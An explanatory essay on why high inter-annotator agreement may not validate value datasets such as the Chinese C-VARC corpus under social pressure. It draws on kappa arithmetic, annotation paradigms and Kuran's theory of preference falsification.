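# Can annotator agreement validate culturally specific value datasets under social pressure?

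## What does agreement between annotators measure?

A value dataset is a collection of labelled rules, questions or comparisons that developers use to train or test an AI system on what is right or acceptable. Some cover the values of a single culture, and their makers often recruit members of that culture as annotators, the people who supply the labels. To show that the labels are sound, the makers usually report agreement, which is how often annotators independently give the same label to the same item.

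*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a corpus of rules based on China's official "core socialist values", includes the rule "Young people should pursue communist ideals". If two annotators separately mark this rule acceptable, *C-VARC* counts the match as support for the label. But the match has several possible explanations. Both annotators may hold the ideal. They may know the official position, meaning the answer that the state or another authority openly endorses, and give it because the task seems to call for it. Or one of them may disagree but think it unwise to say so on record.

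### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two annotators match. It flatters annotators who use one label most of the time, since two people who mark nearly everything acceptable will match often whatever the items are. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the matches that chance alone would produce. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

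κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ the share expected by chance. To obtain pₑ, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) spells out, one takes each label in turn, multiplies the proportion of items to which annotator A gave it by the proportion to which annotator B gave it, and adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means that the annotators disagree more than chance would predict.

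Suppose A and B each label the same 100 rules:

| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: unacceptable** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If two annotators each mark 90 of 100 rules acceptable and their labels match on 90 rules, observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.90. Chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had marked 50 rules acceptable and they still matched on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80, with the same number of disagreements. If both mark all 100 rules acceptable, pₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

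The gap between raw and corrected agreement can be large. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, reports a task with two possible labels in which, for one language, all three annotators agreed on 84% of items and pairs of annotators agreed on 89% on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, is calculated from disagreements rather than matches and can handle any number of annotators, ordered scales and missing labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats kappa values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, though James notes that there are no universally accepted thresholds. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of labels.

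### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients measure reliability, which is whether repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is whether the measurement captures what its makers claim. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1°C on the mercury thermometer and 0.4°C on the infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. If the factory had printed its scale three degrees too high, it would be just as reliable, but every reading would be wrong.

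Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures in computational linguistics, still call reliability a prerequisite for demonstrating validity, because annotators who contradict one another cannot all be right. From consistent labels they infer only that the annotators have "internalized a similar understanding of the annotation guidelines" and will probably go on labelling in the same way. Agreement is therefore evidence of how people understood the task, but it does not by itself show what they believe.

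Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity, because annotators can misread a concept in the same way, share a flawed assumption or follow an ambiguous instruction identically. Several interviewees knew this but still pursued high agreement because they felt outsiders would not otherwise accept their data. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, gives the example that annotators can agree closely about which students are engaged, but a system trained on their labels will systematically miss students who are quietly engaged.

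In those examples the annotators share a misunderstanding. A value dataset on politically sensitive matters can go wrong even when every annotator understands the rule, because the annotators may share a reason for giving one answer. Harvey and colleagues discuss discriminant validity, which a dataset lacks if its labels correlate too strongly with something they are not supposed to measure. If a dataset is meant to record what people value, but its labels follow the official position equally closely whether or not the annotators hold it, the dataset lacks discriminant validity however high its kappa is.

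### Three questions behind one label

Validity depends on what the label is supposed to mean, and "acceptable" can mean at least three things. An annotator who labels the rule about communist ideals may be answering "Do I endorse this?", "Is this the norm where I live?" or "Does this conform to the guideline in front of me?" A committed Party member might say yes to all three, while a private sceptic might say no to the first and, truthfully, yes to the other two. If the dataset has only one column for the label, both can enter the same answer.

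High agreement on the endorsement question is evidence that these annotators share a value, if they answered honestly. It is evidence that their community shares the value only if they are a representative sample, which two people are unlikely to be.

When annotators are asked what the norm is, high agreement is evidence that people know what others expect of them. Annotators can be unanimous about a norm that none of them likes. *NormBank* (2023), a dataset of social norms, asks annotators in which circumstances a behaviour is expected, okay or unexpected, and explicitly distinguishes these descriptions of social life from judgements about what is ethical.

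Agreement on the guideline question mostly shows that the guideline is clear and that the annotators applied it the same way. Agreement could be just as high if the guideline were reversed.

Agreement between annotators can depend on whether they understand the question in the same way. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study of language models that stand in for survey respondents, five annotators identified the socially desirable answer to a series of survey items. Their labels differed on two items, about gay marriage and gay parenting, because one annotator was applying a different normative framework. All five agreed, without needing to change their own views on gay marriage, once the researchers clarified that the standard was the norm prevailing in the country of the survey.

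Dataset makers can ask annotators separately what their community expects and what they personally value. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore complete the annotations from both perspectives. Participants were asked to report their community's expectations "even when you personally disagree", and to report what they themselves considered important without substituting the mainstream position. The two sets of answers were similar but not identical, although the same people gave both. Yao and colleagues add that existing methods of collecting cultural data do not separate the two perspectives, so users of the data cannot tell personal endorsement from perceived expectation.

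Asking participants to answer from two perspectives removes a confusion about the task, but it does not necessarily remove social pressure. A participant who worries about who might see the answers can give the expected one from both perspectives, so the measured gap between them may be smaller than the real one.

### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset makers should decide in advance whether they want annotators' own views. In descriptive annotation, the makers invite those views and treat the dataset as a detailed survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, they discourage those views, write one belief into the guidelines and ask annotators to apply it, as a social media company does when it needs posts labelled according to its content policy. Neither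 approach is better in general. Röttger and colleagues object to leaving the choice open, which produces data that neither survey a range of beliefs nor apply one consistently.

To show the difference, they had 60 annotators in the UK, in three random groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They had picked posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to disregard what others might think. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and was told to disregard personal feelings. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

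| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The posts were identical and annotators were randomly assigned to groups, so the instructions caused the rise in agreement from 0.20 to 0.78. The descriptive group shows that British annotators do not largely share a view of what is hateful, though the 0.78 alone might suggest that they do. The control group suggests that asking about criteria instead of personal feelings does little to raise agreement when the criteria amount to a short definition. Without detailed guidelines, annotators seem to have fallen back on their own opinions.

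Agreement therefore means something different under each approach. Röttger and colleagues consider it a useful but noisy measure of quality in prescriptive work, where disagreement points to an annotator's error or a gap in the guidelines. In descriptive work, it can at best indicate how subjective the task is. A descriptive dataset also needs far more annotators to represent a population, dozens or even hundreds per item. The norm question doesn't fit neatly into either category, because annotators give their own judgement of other people's expectations.

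*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), a later proposal for prescriptive annotation, observes that annotators generally don't record which guideline they used for each item. Without that record, a finished label doesn't show whether it came from a written rule or from the annotator's own judgement.

### Agreement when no answer is the approved one

Annotators can also identify values without approving or rejecting anything. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked people which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values a short Russian text expresses, among them security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. People were not asked whether the situation was morally acceptable, and no authority had endorsed an answer.

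Twelve annotators labelled 1,000 texts, with two annotators independently labelling each text. Conditions favoured agreement, because the annotators had a guide with definitions and examples and the researchers had kept only texts for which two language models had already named the same value. The two annotators still chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts, a kappa of 0.58. (With ten labels in roughly equal use, chance agreement is about 0.10, so kappa is about (0.624 − 0.10) / 0.90.) Of the 624 texts on which the annotators agreed, they chose the models' value for 611 and a different value for 13.

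So people can differ a good deal over values when there is no obvious pressure to give a particular answer. But choosing between ten values, some of them similar, is harder than accepting or rejecting a rule, so 0.58 shouldn't be treated as the normal level of sincere agreement, and a higher score isn't by itself a reason to suspect a dataset.

Annotators' own values can also influence which values they recognize in a text. In *Whose Values?* (2025), annotators judged which of 19 values appeared in social media posts, and the average rank correlation between their ratings was only 0.20. For eight of the values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly annotators held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

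### Private and public preferences

The two annotators in the opening example may not mean what they mark, and social scientists have terms for this. A person's private preference is what they favour when no one else can find out, and their public preference is what they express when others can. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for cases where perceived pressure leads someone to express a public preference that differs from their private one. Survey researchers use a related term, sensitivity bias, for the error in answers that arises when respondents fear judgement or punishment. One form of it is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

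Whether a label falsifies a preference depends on what the annotator was asked. An annotator who privately rejects communist ideals may mark the rule acceptable because the guideline says such rules are acceptable. That annotator has done the job correctly and has not falsified a preference. If the same annotator is asked for a personal opinion and gives the same label out of worry about who will read it, that is preference falsification.

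## How has agreement been used to validate a dataset of China's official values?

Two groups of annotators checked C-VARC, the corpus that includes the rule about communist ideals. Forty annotators judged whether rules conformed to a framework of official values. Five others chose what they considered the best action in a set of scenarios. Both checks produced high figures, but only the second group gave their own views.

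Wu and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2025 and have revised it several times, most recently in October 2026. Their corpus contains 257,609 short rules under the twelve core socialist values that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. Four concern the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). Wu and colleagues divide these values into 50 "derived values", such as maintaining national unity under patriotism. Freedom here means individual choice "within the legal framework", and harmony includes social stability and harmony between classes.

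Many of the rules, such as "Helping the underprivileged is commendable behavior", would be uncontroversial in most countries. For these rules, the official position and private opinion probably coincide, so it makes little difference which one an annotator had in mind. The distinction matters for the politically sensitive rules, which are in the same corpus and covered by the same agreement figure.

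### From source texts to rules

More than half of the rules began as text collected from the web. Others came from *People's Daily* (the Communist Party's newspaper), the question-and-answer site Zhihu, an encyclopedia dataset and two Chinese research datasets. About 27% came from Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus, two English-language collections of moral rules developed mainly in a Western context.

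Qwen2.5-72B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did most of the processing that turned this material into a corpus. It kept or discarded each English-language rule. The prompt listed the core and derived values, described the framework as following "the values of socialism with Chinese characteristics", and instructed the model to discard any rule that was unrelated to the framework or that "clearly does not align with Chinese morals".

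The Chinese texts contained few ready-made rules, so the model removed passages that had nothing to do with values and then extracted rules from the rest. For example, it turned a report of looting in a cornfield into "Raiding ancient tombs is immoral behavior". The extraction guidelines, adapted from Social Chemistry 101, required each rule to describe a cultural expectation as if explaining it to a five-year-old. The rules were therefore already statements of norms when annotators saw them.

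To choose a model for the extraction, Wu and colleagues had three people judge 100 rules from each of three candidate models. The judges approved 92.33% of Qwen's rules, 90.33% of DeepSeek-V3's and 89.67% of GPT-4o's.

The filtering may have raised the later agreement figure. Annotators are most likely to disagree about rules that barely fit the framework or fall outside it, and the model had already removed the English-language rules that clearly fell outside it.

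### Forty annotators check for conformity

Wu and colleagues recruited the forty annotators through online postings and chose people with a background in artificial intelligence or philosophy. After training with worked examples, the annotators checked whether each rule was related to values, whether it violated the Chinese value system, whether it contained both a judgement and an action, and whether it was complete. They recorded the result as one of three labels:

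| Label | Meaning | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Related to values and consistent with the framework | 33,816 | 93.9% |
| 0 | Unrelated to values | 1,980 | 5.5% |
| −1 | In breach of the framework | 204 | 0.6% |

The instruction for the last label is "If the Rule violates the Chinese value system, mark it as -1". The annotator then had to write a replacement that conformed. In the training example, the rule "Proposing your ideas about compensating surrogate mothers is a good thing" receives a −1, and its replacement is "Surrogacy is illegal and seriously violates ethical principles." The new rule is a different opinion on the same subject, and it replaces the old one in the corpus.

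This is prescriptive annotation, and annotators were not asked in the instructions whether they agreed with the framework. An annotator who thought paid surrogacy should be legal would still have been right to mark the example −1, and had nowhere to record the objection. Wu and colleagues assigned two annotators to every rule to reduce "potential ethical biases among the annotators", which makes sense if a personal view counts as an error in applying the framework, but would not in a survey of what people value.

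When two annotators chose different labels, a third broke the tie. When they chose the same label but wrote different replacements, the third chose the version that was closer to Chinese values and more complete, or wrote a new one. A kappa calculated from the labels does not measure disagreement about replacements, although such disagreement can change a rule's content.

Annotators spent an average of about six seconds on each rule, including any rewriting. The 36,000 rules were split into 40 groups of 900, and each annotator took about three hours to complete two groups, or 1,800 rules. Six seconds is enough to read a rule of up to 20 Chinese characters and notice that it has nothing to do with values, but it leaves little time to consider a borderline case. A hurried annotator who marks a rule 1 by default will be right about 94% of the time.

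Cohen's kappa for this exercise was above 0.85, which indicates strong agreement, but only on whether a rule conformed to the framework.

In *CAPC-CG*, Sun, Chang and colleagues had trained coders classify Chinese central government directives from 1949 to 2023 by how clear or ambiguous their signals were. The coders reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, almost the same as the C-VARC figure, and Sun and colleagues present it as evidence of reliability. A reader would not conclude from this agreement that the coders supported the directives. Readers could more easily mistake agreement for support in C-VARC because its labels concern right and wrong.

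The forty annotators also saw only about 14% of the corpus. Qwen2.5-72B labelled the rest, with five human-labelled examples, selected by derived value, in the prompt for each rule. Every rule that people checked therefore helped determine the labels of about six that they did not check, and the kappa does not cover those labels.

### Rare breaches hardly affect kappa

Even as a measure of conformity, the kappa provides almost no information about the rules that breach the framework, because there are so few of them. The counts in the table allow an estimate of their number.

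Suppose that both annotators used the three labels at the final frequencies: 33,816 rules marked 1, 1,980 marked 0 and 204 marked −1. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares:

pₑ = 0.9393² + 0.0550² + 0.0057² ≈ 0.885

Now suppose that the two annotators agreed on every other rule but split on all 204 breaches, so that whenever one of them marked a rule −1 the other marked it 1. Observed agreement would be 1 − 204/36,000, or 0.9943, and kappa would be

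κ = (0.9943 − 0.8854) / (1 − 0.8854) ≈ 0.95

Two annotators who never agreed that a rule violated the Chinese value system could thus score well above the reported 0.85. The simplification about frequencies has little effect on this result. If each annotator had found a different half of the 204 breaches, each would have used −1 only 102 times, and kappa would still round to 0.95.

A separate kappa for the −1 label would show the problem. If all the other labels are merged into one category, the same two annotators match on 99.4% of the rules. Chance would produce the same rate, so kappa falls to about zero.

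With chance agreement at 0.885, a kappa of exactly 0.85 corresponds to about 620 disagreements among the 36,000 rules, three times the number of breaches. The annotators must therefore have initially given matching labels to at least 1,560 of the 2,184 rules that ended up with a 0 (irrelevant) or a −1 (breach). Only 204 of those 2,184 rules are breaches, so most of the matches concern irrelevant rules. This means the annotators were consistent in recognizing rules that had nothing to do with values, but the overall kappa doesn't show whether they were equally consistent in recognizing breaches.

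The published agreement figure would be much the same whether or not the annotators agreed about the breaches. Their agreement on these rules may have been excellent, since a case such as paying someone to compensate a surrogate mother is easy to judge once the training has covered it.

### Five annotators choose for themselves

The second exercise comes closer to measuring what people endorse. Wu and colleagues picked six sensitive themes and paired rules from C-VARC with opposing rules from Social Chemistry 101 or the Moral Integrity Corpus. They used Qwen2.5-72B to generate 170 scenarios from these pairs, each with three possible actions: one following the C-VARC rule, one following the opposing rule, and a distractor. Five people with a Chinese cultural background, none of whom had worked on the corpus, chose one action in each scenario.

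Several features of the design reduce the pressure to give a particular answer. The annotators did not know which option came from which source. Their only instruction was to "select the most appropriate course of action from your perspective", which Wu and colleagues kept short to avoid suggesting any values. They had about 1.5 hours for 170 scenarios, or half a minute each, which was more time than the forty had. The paper reports every annotator's results separately, including the low ones.

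The table shows how often people and language models chose the C-VARC option. In the current version of the paper, the model figures are averages over seven models.

| Theme | Scenarios | Five annotators, average | Lowest to highest annotator | Seven models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | at least 0.72 |
| Firearms | 35 | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.00 | at least 0.72 |
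| Suicide | 30 | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.00 | at least 0.72 |
| Surrogacy | 35 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 1.00 | at least 0.72 |
| Politics | 50 | 0.86 | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.571 |
| Prejudice | 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 1.00 | at least 0.72 |

These selection rates measure how often each person sided with the corpus, so two people who both score 0.80 may have departed from it in different scenarios. The low figure for prejudice means little because, with only five scenarios, a single choice changes an annotator's score by 0.20.

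Wu and colleagues summarize the annotators' overall rates as at least 87.5%; the highest is 98.2%. Recalculating them from the results by theme shows that each is a simple average over all six themes, including Politics, so one scenario about prejudice counts ten times as much as one about politics. Weighting by the number of scenarios changes the range only slightly, to about 89–98%. Leaving out Politics would raise the lowest rate to 91%. However, the abstract puts the human figure next to one for models, at least 72.0%, that excludes Politics, so the two are not directly comparable.

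### Opposed rules and moderate opinions

The rates also depend on what the annotators had to choose between. These are some of the pairs behind the scenarios:

| Theme | Rule from C-VARC | Opposing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Do not sell drugs. | It's fine to sell drugs. |
| Surrogacy | Surrogacy is unethical. | It's good to help others have children via surrogacy. |
| Politics | Supporting communism is good. | You shouldn't try to implement a communist government. |

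All five annotators sided with C-VARC in every scenario about drugs. Nearly all the models did too, including the American models Llama-3 and GPT-4o, according to an earlier version of the paper that gives results for each model. This agreement shows that the annotators reject drug dealing, but it cannot show that C-VARC represents Chinese values better than another dataset would, because most people anywhere, including in the West, would reject the opinion "It's fine to sell drugs."

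The surrogacy pair is more informative because people in different countries disagree about surrogacy. Still, no option fits someone who accepts it only for relatives or only without payment.

In the political theme, a person could often accept both opposing rules. C-VARC's "Pursuing communism should be respected" is paired with "It is bad to live under communist rule", but someone who believes in freedom of conscience and dislikes one-party government could agree with both. Another C-VARC rule, "Some people prefer communism", is a statement of fact that a convinced anti-communist has no reason to deny. An annotator who picks the corresponding action may be expressing tolerance or find the alternative too extreme.

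The wording of the instruction is also ambiguous. "From your perspective" asks for a personal judgement, but "most appropriate" can refer to what is fitting in the annotator's society. Someone who privately has no interest in communism might still think it appropriate to encourage a student in a scenario who expresses communist ideals.

When the options are this far apart, a high selection rate mostly rules out the more extreme one. A better test would offer positions that ordinary people in China hold, including indifference, and show how the choices spread across them.

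### Politics as the exception

People and models differ most on Politics, where the annotators chose the C-VARC option 86% of the time and the models 57.1%. The gap is 29 points, compared with at most 28 points on any other theme. In the earlier version, the models' average on Politics was lower, at 0.504, and the results ranged from 0.25 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.86 for ByteDance's Doubao. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that Chinese and Western models have different political orientations. The results did not fully fit that interpretation, because Qwen2.5-72B, the Chinese model that had helped to build the corpus, chose the corpus's political options only 39% of the time.

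The gap between people and models may arise because people in China hold these views more often than the writers of the models' training text. It may also arise because people in China know which answer is expected on this subject and have a reason to give it. The selection rates are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

The Politics results give some evidence against uniform pressure. The five annotators chose the C-VARC option at rates of 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.68. Together they turned it down in 35 of 250 choices, and one annotator did so in 16 of 50 scenarios. At least two people were evidently willing to depart from the official line repeatedly, in an exercise run by researchers in their own country. Some of the 35 choices may have been for the distractor rather than the anti-communist option, so they may not all be dissent, but the annotators were not unanimous.

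One annotator's open disagreement is weak evidence about whether another is hiding theirs. The annotator who scored 0.96 may be a sincere supporter or a more cautious sceptic, and the one who scored 0.68 may also have held back in some scenarios. The spread in scores shows only that whatever pressure existed did not produce complete conformity.

Five people are also too few to represent a country. If 20% of Chinese adults rejected a rule and said so freely, a random sample of five would include none of them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The five annotators were not a random sample, since Wu and colleagues recruited them online as well.

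### Who could see the answers

The risk an annotator takes by dissenting depends partly on who can link the answers to a name. Wu and colleagues report that all 45 annotators signed informed consent forms and earned 1.5 times the local minimum wage. They do not mention whether the annotators were anonymous, who could see individual answers, or what the annotators were told about this. The signed forms suggest that someone on the project knew the names, although researchers often store consent forms separately from the data.

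In November 2025 Ping Wu, the paper's first author, signed Scientific Data's *Human Data Submission Checklist*, which the journal requires for any data that originate from humans. Wu classified the corpus as material from public sources with no new personal data, which lets authors skip the question about ethics board approval. The accompanying note describes "complete anonymization", meaning that the published rules no longer contain the original texts or any information about the users who wrote them. This protects people who posted on Zhihu, but it has no bearing on whether an annotator could reject a rule about communism without being identified.

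This matters mainly for the five annotators who were asked for their own perspective on 50 political scenarios. The other forty were applying a framework, so an honest answer revealed nothing about their politics.

### How the claims have changed

The paper's claims about what the two exercises establish have become more careful in successive versions. The conclusion of an earlier version described "over 250,000 human-annotated rules", although people had checked 36,000. The current abstract gives the smaller number and reports the kappa for those rules.

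The earlier version also reported that the models chose C-VARC options in over 70.5% of cases "across all themes". That figure was the lowest average for any single model over the six themes, and the seven models together averaged less on Politics and surrogacy. The current version reports the five non-political themes separately. The earlier version claimed that annotators showed over 87.5% agreement on all themes, but the averages for Politics and prejudice were lower. The current version correctly applies the figure to the annotators' overall rates.

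The most consequential change is in what the human results are said to confirm. In a preprint on another server, Wu and colleagues wrote that the choices of the seven models and five annotators confirmed the corpus's "universality, cultural relevance, and strong alignment with Chinese values". Five people from one country could not have confirmed universality under any study design. The current version makes no such claim. It presents C-VARC as a Chinese normative resource, states the scope of the corpus explicitly and does not claim that the rules are morally true.

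The first exercise supports the corpus reasonably well for that narrower purpose. It provides evidence that annotators could apply the framework consistently, at least in separating relevant from irrelevant rules. This is useful to a developer who needs rules consistent with the core socialist values, for instance to build a test or to train a model (Wu and colleagues report gains on Chinese moral benchmarks). For evidence of what people in China value, a developer has only the second exercise, which had five participants and widely separated options.

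### A population survey in South Korea

Dataset makers can also use a survey to determine a country's values. *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models reflect the social values of South Koreans, using reference answers from a survey of 6,174 adults. Each question received 219 responses on average.

They began with subjects on which Koreans were likely to differ. They compiled 1,644 keywords from reports on social conflict and a year of news coverage, then used GPT-3.5-Turbo to turn these and news articles into draft questions. Thirty-four people revised the drafts, and seven of them checked the results again. Survey participants then rated their agreement with each item on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

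The online sample did not match Korea's population. For example, people aged 60 and over made up 11.47% of respondents but 19.96% of Koreans. Lee and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to responses from underrepresented groups, based on age, gender, education, region and income. C-VARC has no comparable step, and checking conformity to a framework does not require one.

The larger difference is how they treat disagreement. In C-VARC, a third annotator resolves it, leaving the rule with one label. Lee and colleagues keep the whole distribution of answers, because a majority label would discard everyone else's. A model that answers "agree" to a question earns a score equal to the share of Koreans who chose "agree". A model that always picked the most popular answer would average 0.450, so even the most popular answer typically had the support of fewer than half the respondents.

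That figure is not directly comparable with C-VARC's 0.85 or 87.5%, because the Korean questions were chosen to cover contested subjects, and people are more likely to differ when choosing among five levels of agreement than among three labels or options. But the comparison shows what a dataset of a country's values can look like when its makers ask many people for their own opinions and do not require one answer. It also shows that official involvement need not determine the content. A body that reviews datasets for the Korean government assessed *KorNAT* and approved its quality, but the answers still came from the survey.

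Surveying more people does not make them more candid. Lee and colleagues screened out careless participants with implausible questions that any attentive person would answer the same way, and with reworded versions of the same question that tested consistency. A respondent who consistently gave the socially expected answer would have passed both checks.

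## How can social pressure produce agreement, and can statistics on the labels reveal it?

An annotator who always gives the expected answer will be consistent and will agree with everyone else who does the same, so a check for careless answers won't catch them. Kuran's theory of preference falsification explains why many people might do this at the same time. Kuran (1987), in *Chameleon voters and public choice*, modelled votes in which everyone can see which policy a person supports. In this model, a policy can receive strong public support even if few people would back it in a secret ballot.

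### What a person weighs before speaking

In the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran describes three considerations. Intrinsic utility is the value a person places on the outcome itself. Reputational utility depends on how others react to the person's stance, and expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks. An annotator who privately rejects the rule about communist ideals might care whether AI systems promote it (intrinsic), worry that an employer will learn of the objection (reputational) and dislike having to mark the rule acceptable (expressive).

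Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates the trade-off with a policy scale from 0 to 100. Suppose someone wants the policy set at 30 and would find it most satisfying to say so, but would get the best reception by saying 70. They will say 30 if they care little about their reputation, or 70 if they care little about candour and don't expect to affect the outcome. If all three considerations matter to them, they will probably say something in between.

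The outcome often matters least. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, omits it from a model of political revolutions, because one person has a negligible influence on a country's political order. The utility of taking a public stance is then

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

where x is the private preference, y is the public one, R is reputational utility and N is the utility of integrity. N is greatest when y equals x and falls as the gap between them widens. People falsify their preferences when the gain in reputation exceeds the loss of integrity, so a mild sceptic gives way sooner than a committed opponent.

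Rasmusen objects that people in small groups often speak up because they hope to influence the decision. An annotator's vote can settle a label when only two or three people vote, but each label covers one rule among thousands. An honest label will therefore barely change how the trained model behaves, while the annotator alone bears any penalty for it.

### How false statements add to the pressure

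In Kuran's model, the reputational reward for joining a camp grows with the share of people who publicly support it, because supporters give one another company, approval and a sense of importance. Since nobody can tell pretended supporters from sincere ones, each false statement makes the official camp look larger and makes honesty a little more damaging to the next person's reputation.

People's public answers can depend heavily on what others say. Suppose ten people privately reject an official position, but each will say so only if enough others already have. Two of them need one other open dissenter, and the remaining eight need 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9. Nobody goes first, so all ten publicly support the position. If one of the first two becomes willing to speak alone, the other joins, then the person who needs two, and eventually all ten dissent. The group would go from unanimous support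 to unanimous dissent without anyone's private opinion changing.

Kuran uses this mechanism to explain why the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised well-informed people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. If many Iranians were hiding their opposition, public support would have been a poor guide to the Shah's real strength. The history fits this explanation but does not prove it, because some people may have changed their minds as events unfolded. Reports collected after a revolution don't settle this either, because former supporters of the old government have a reason to claim they had always opposed it.

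Pressure to agree can come mainly from what people believe others think, rather than from state punishment. Reviewing Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* in The New Republic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts how the Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak for writing *Doctor Zhivago*, although its members widely admired him and the novel. Kuran argues that the state had too few resources to terrorize everyone, and that people mostly responded to what they believed others thought or considered normal. A researcher who treated the votes as labels would have found perfect agreement.

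People may also criticize dissenters to make their own conformity look sincere. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested this in laboratory experiments. In two of them, a wine tasting and an evaluation of an academic text, participants who had gone along with a group judgement under social pressure then publicly criticized the one person who had not. In a third, people who enforced a norm came across as genuinely supporting it. The experiments show that a person's eagerness to defend a norm is poor evidence of private endorsement. They don't show how often people enforce norms insincerely under an authoritarian government, because judging wine and academic prose carries no political risk.

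Such enforcement could help an unpopular position spread. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) simulated a population in which a few fanatics support a norm and the vast majority oppose it. The norm could not take over when everyone was connected to everyone else, but when members could see only their immediate neighbours, it could become established locally and then spread. The simulation shows only that strong public support for a position is possible without many sincere supporters.

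### Knowledge falsification

A person who pretends to hold an opinion may also have to pretend to believe the reasons for it. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification, which means misrepresenting, under perceived pressure, what one knows or believes to be true. An annotator who privately doubts that communist ideals are good for young people, but has to explain an "acceptable" label, might write that such ideals reduce crime without believing it. Asking annotators to justify their labels is therefore a weak check on sincerity, since someone with a reason to falsify the label has the same reason to falsify the explanation.

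Knowledge falsification also affects what other people believe. If everyone repeats the arguments for a position and keeps quiet about the arguments against it, people who grow up later may never hear an objection. Sunstein, summarizing this part of the theory in The New Republic, writes that ideas people first treat as unthinkable can eventually become "unthought". Dissenters may also change their own opinions to match everyone else's, because it is distressing to believe something that others all consider offensive or stupid. Pressure can therefore produce sincere endorsement over time, and an honest annotator today may hold an opinion that earlier annotators would only have pretended to hold.

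People can follow others without falsifying their own views. Rasmusen gives the example of a group in a Korean restaurant who let one diner choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgement more than their own. Similarly, an annotator who is unsure about a rule and sincerely defers to the common view gives a label that looks the same as one given out of fear.

### A model of annotation under pressure

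A simple model shows what hidden dissent does to agreement. Suppose annotators give their personal opinion on each item. A share p of the population from which they come privately endorse the official position, and everyone else dissents. A share f of the dissenters hide their opinion and give the official answer. The share who publicly give the official answer, q, is then

q = p + (1 − p)f

Two annotators match if both give the official answer or both reject it, so observed agreement is

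pₒ = q² + (1 − q)²

Chance agreement depends on the mix of items. Suppose the official answer is "yes, acceptable" for half the items and "no, unacceptable" for the other half. Each annotator will then use both labels equally often, whatever the value of q. Chance agreement is 0.5, and

κ = (q² + (1 − q)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (2q − 1)²

The table applies the formula to three populations. The last column gives the kappa that each would produce if nobody hid their dissent.

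| Population | Privately endorse (p) | Dissenters who hide it (f) | Publicly endorse (q) | Kappa | Kappa without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere consensus | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Divided opinion | 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Majority dissent | 0.30 | about 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

In all three populations, two annotators match on 90.5% of items and kappa is 0.81, a level of agreement many dataset makers would call strong. Yet in the divided population, more than a third of those who give the official answer privately reject it (0.35 / 0.95 ≈ 37%), and in the population where most people dissent, more than two-thirds do.

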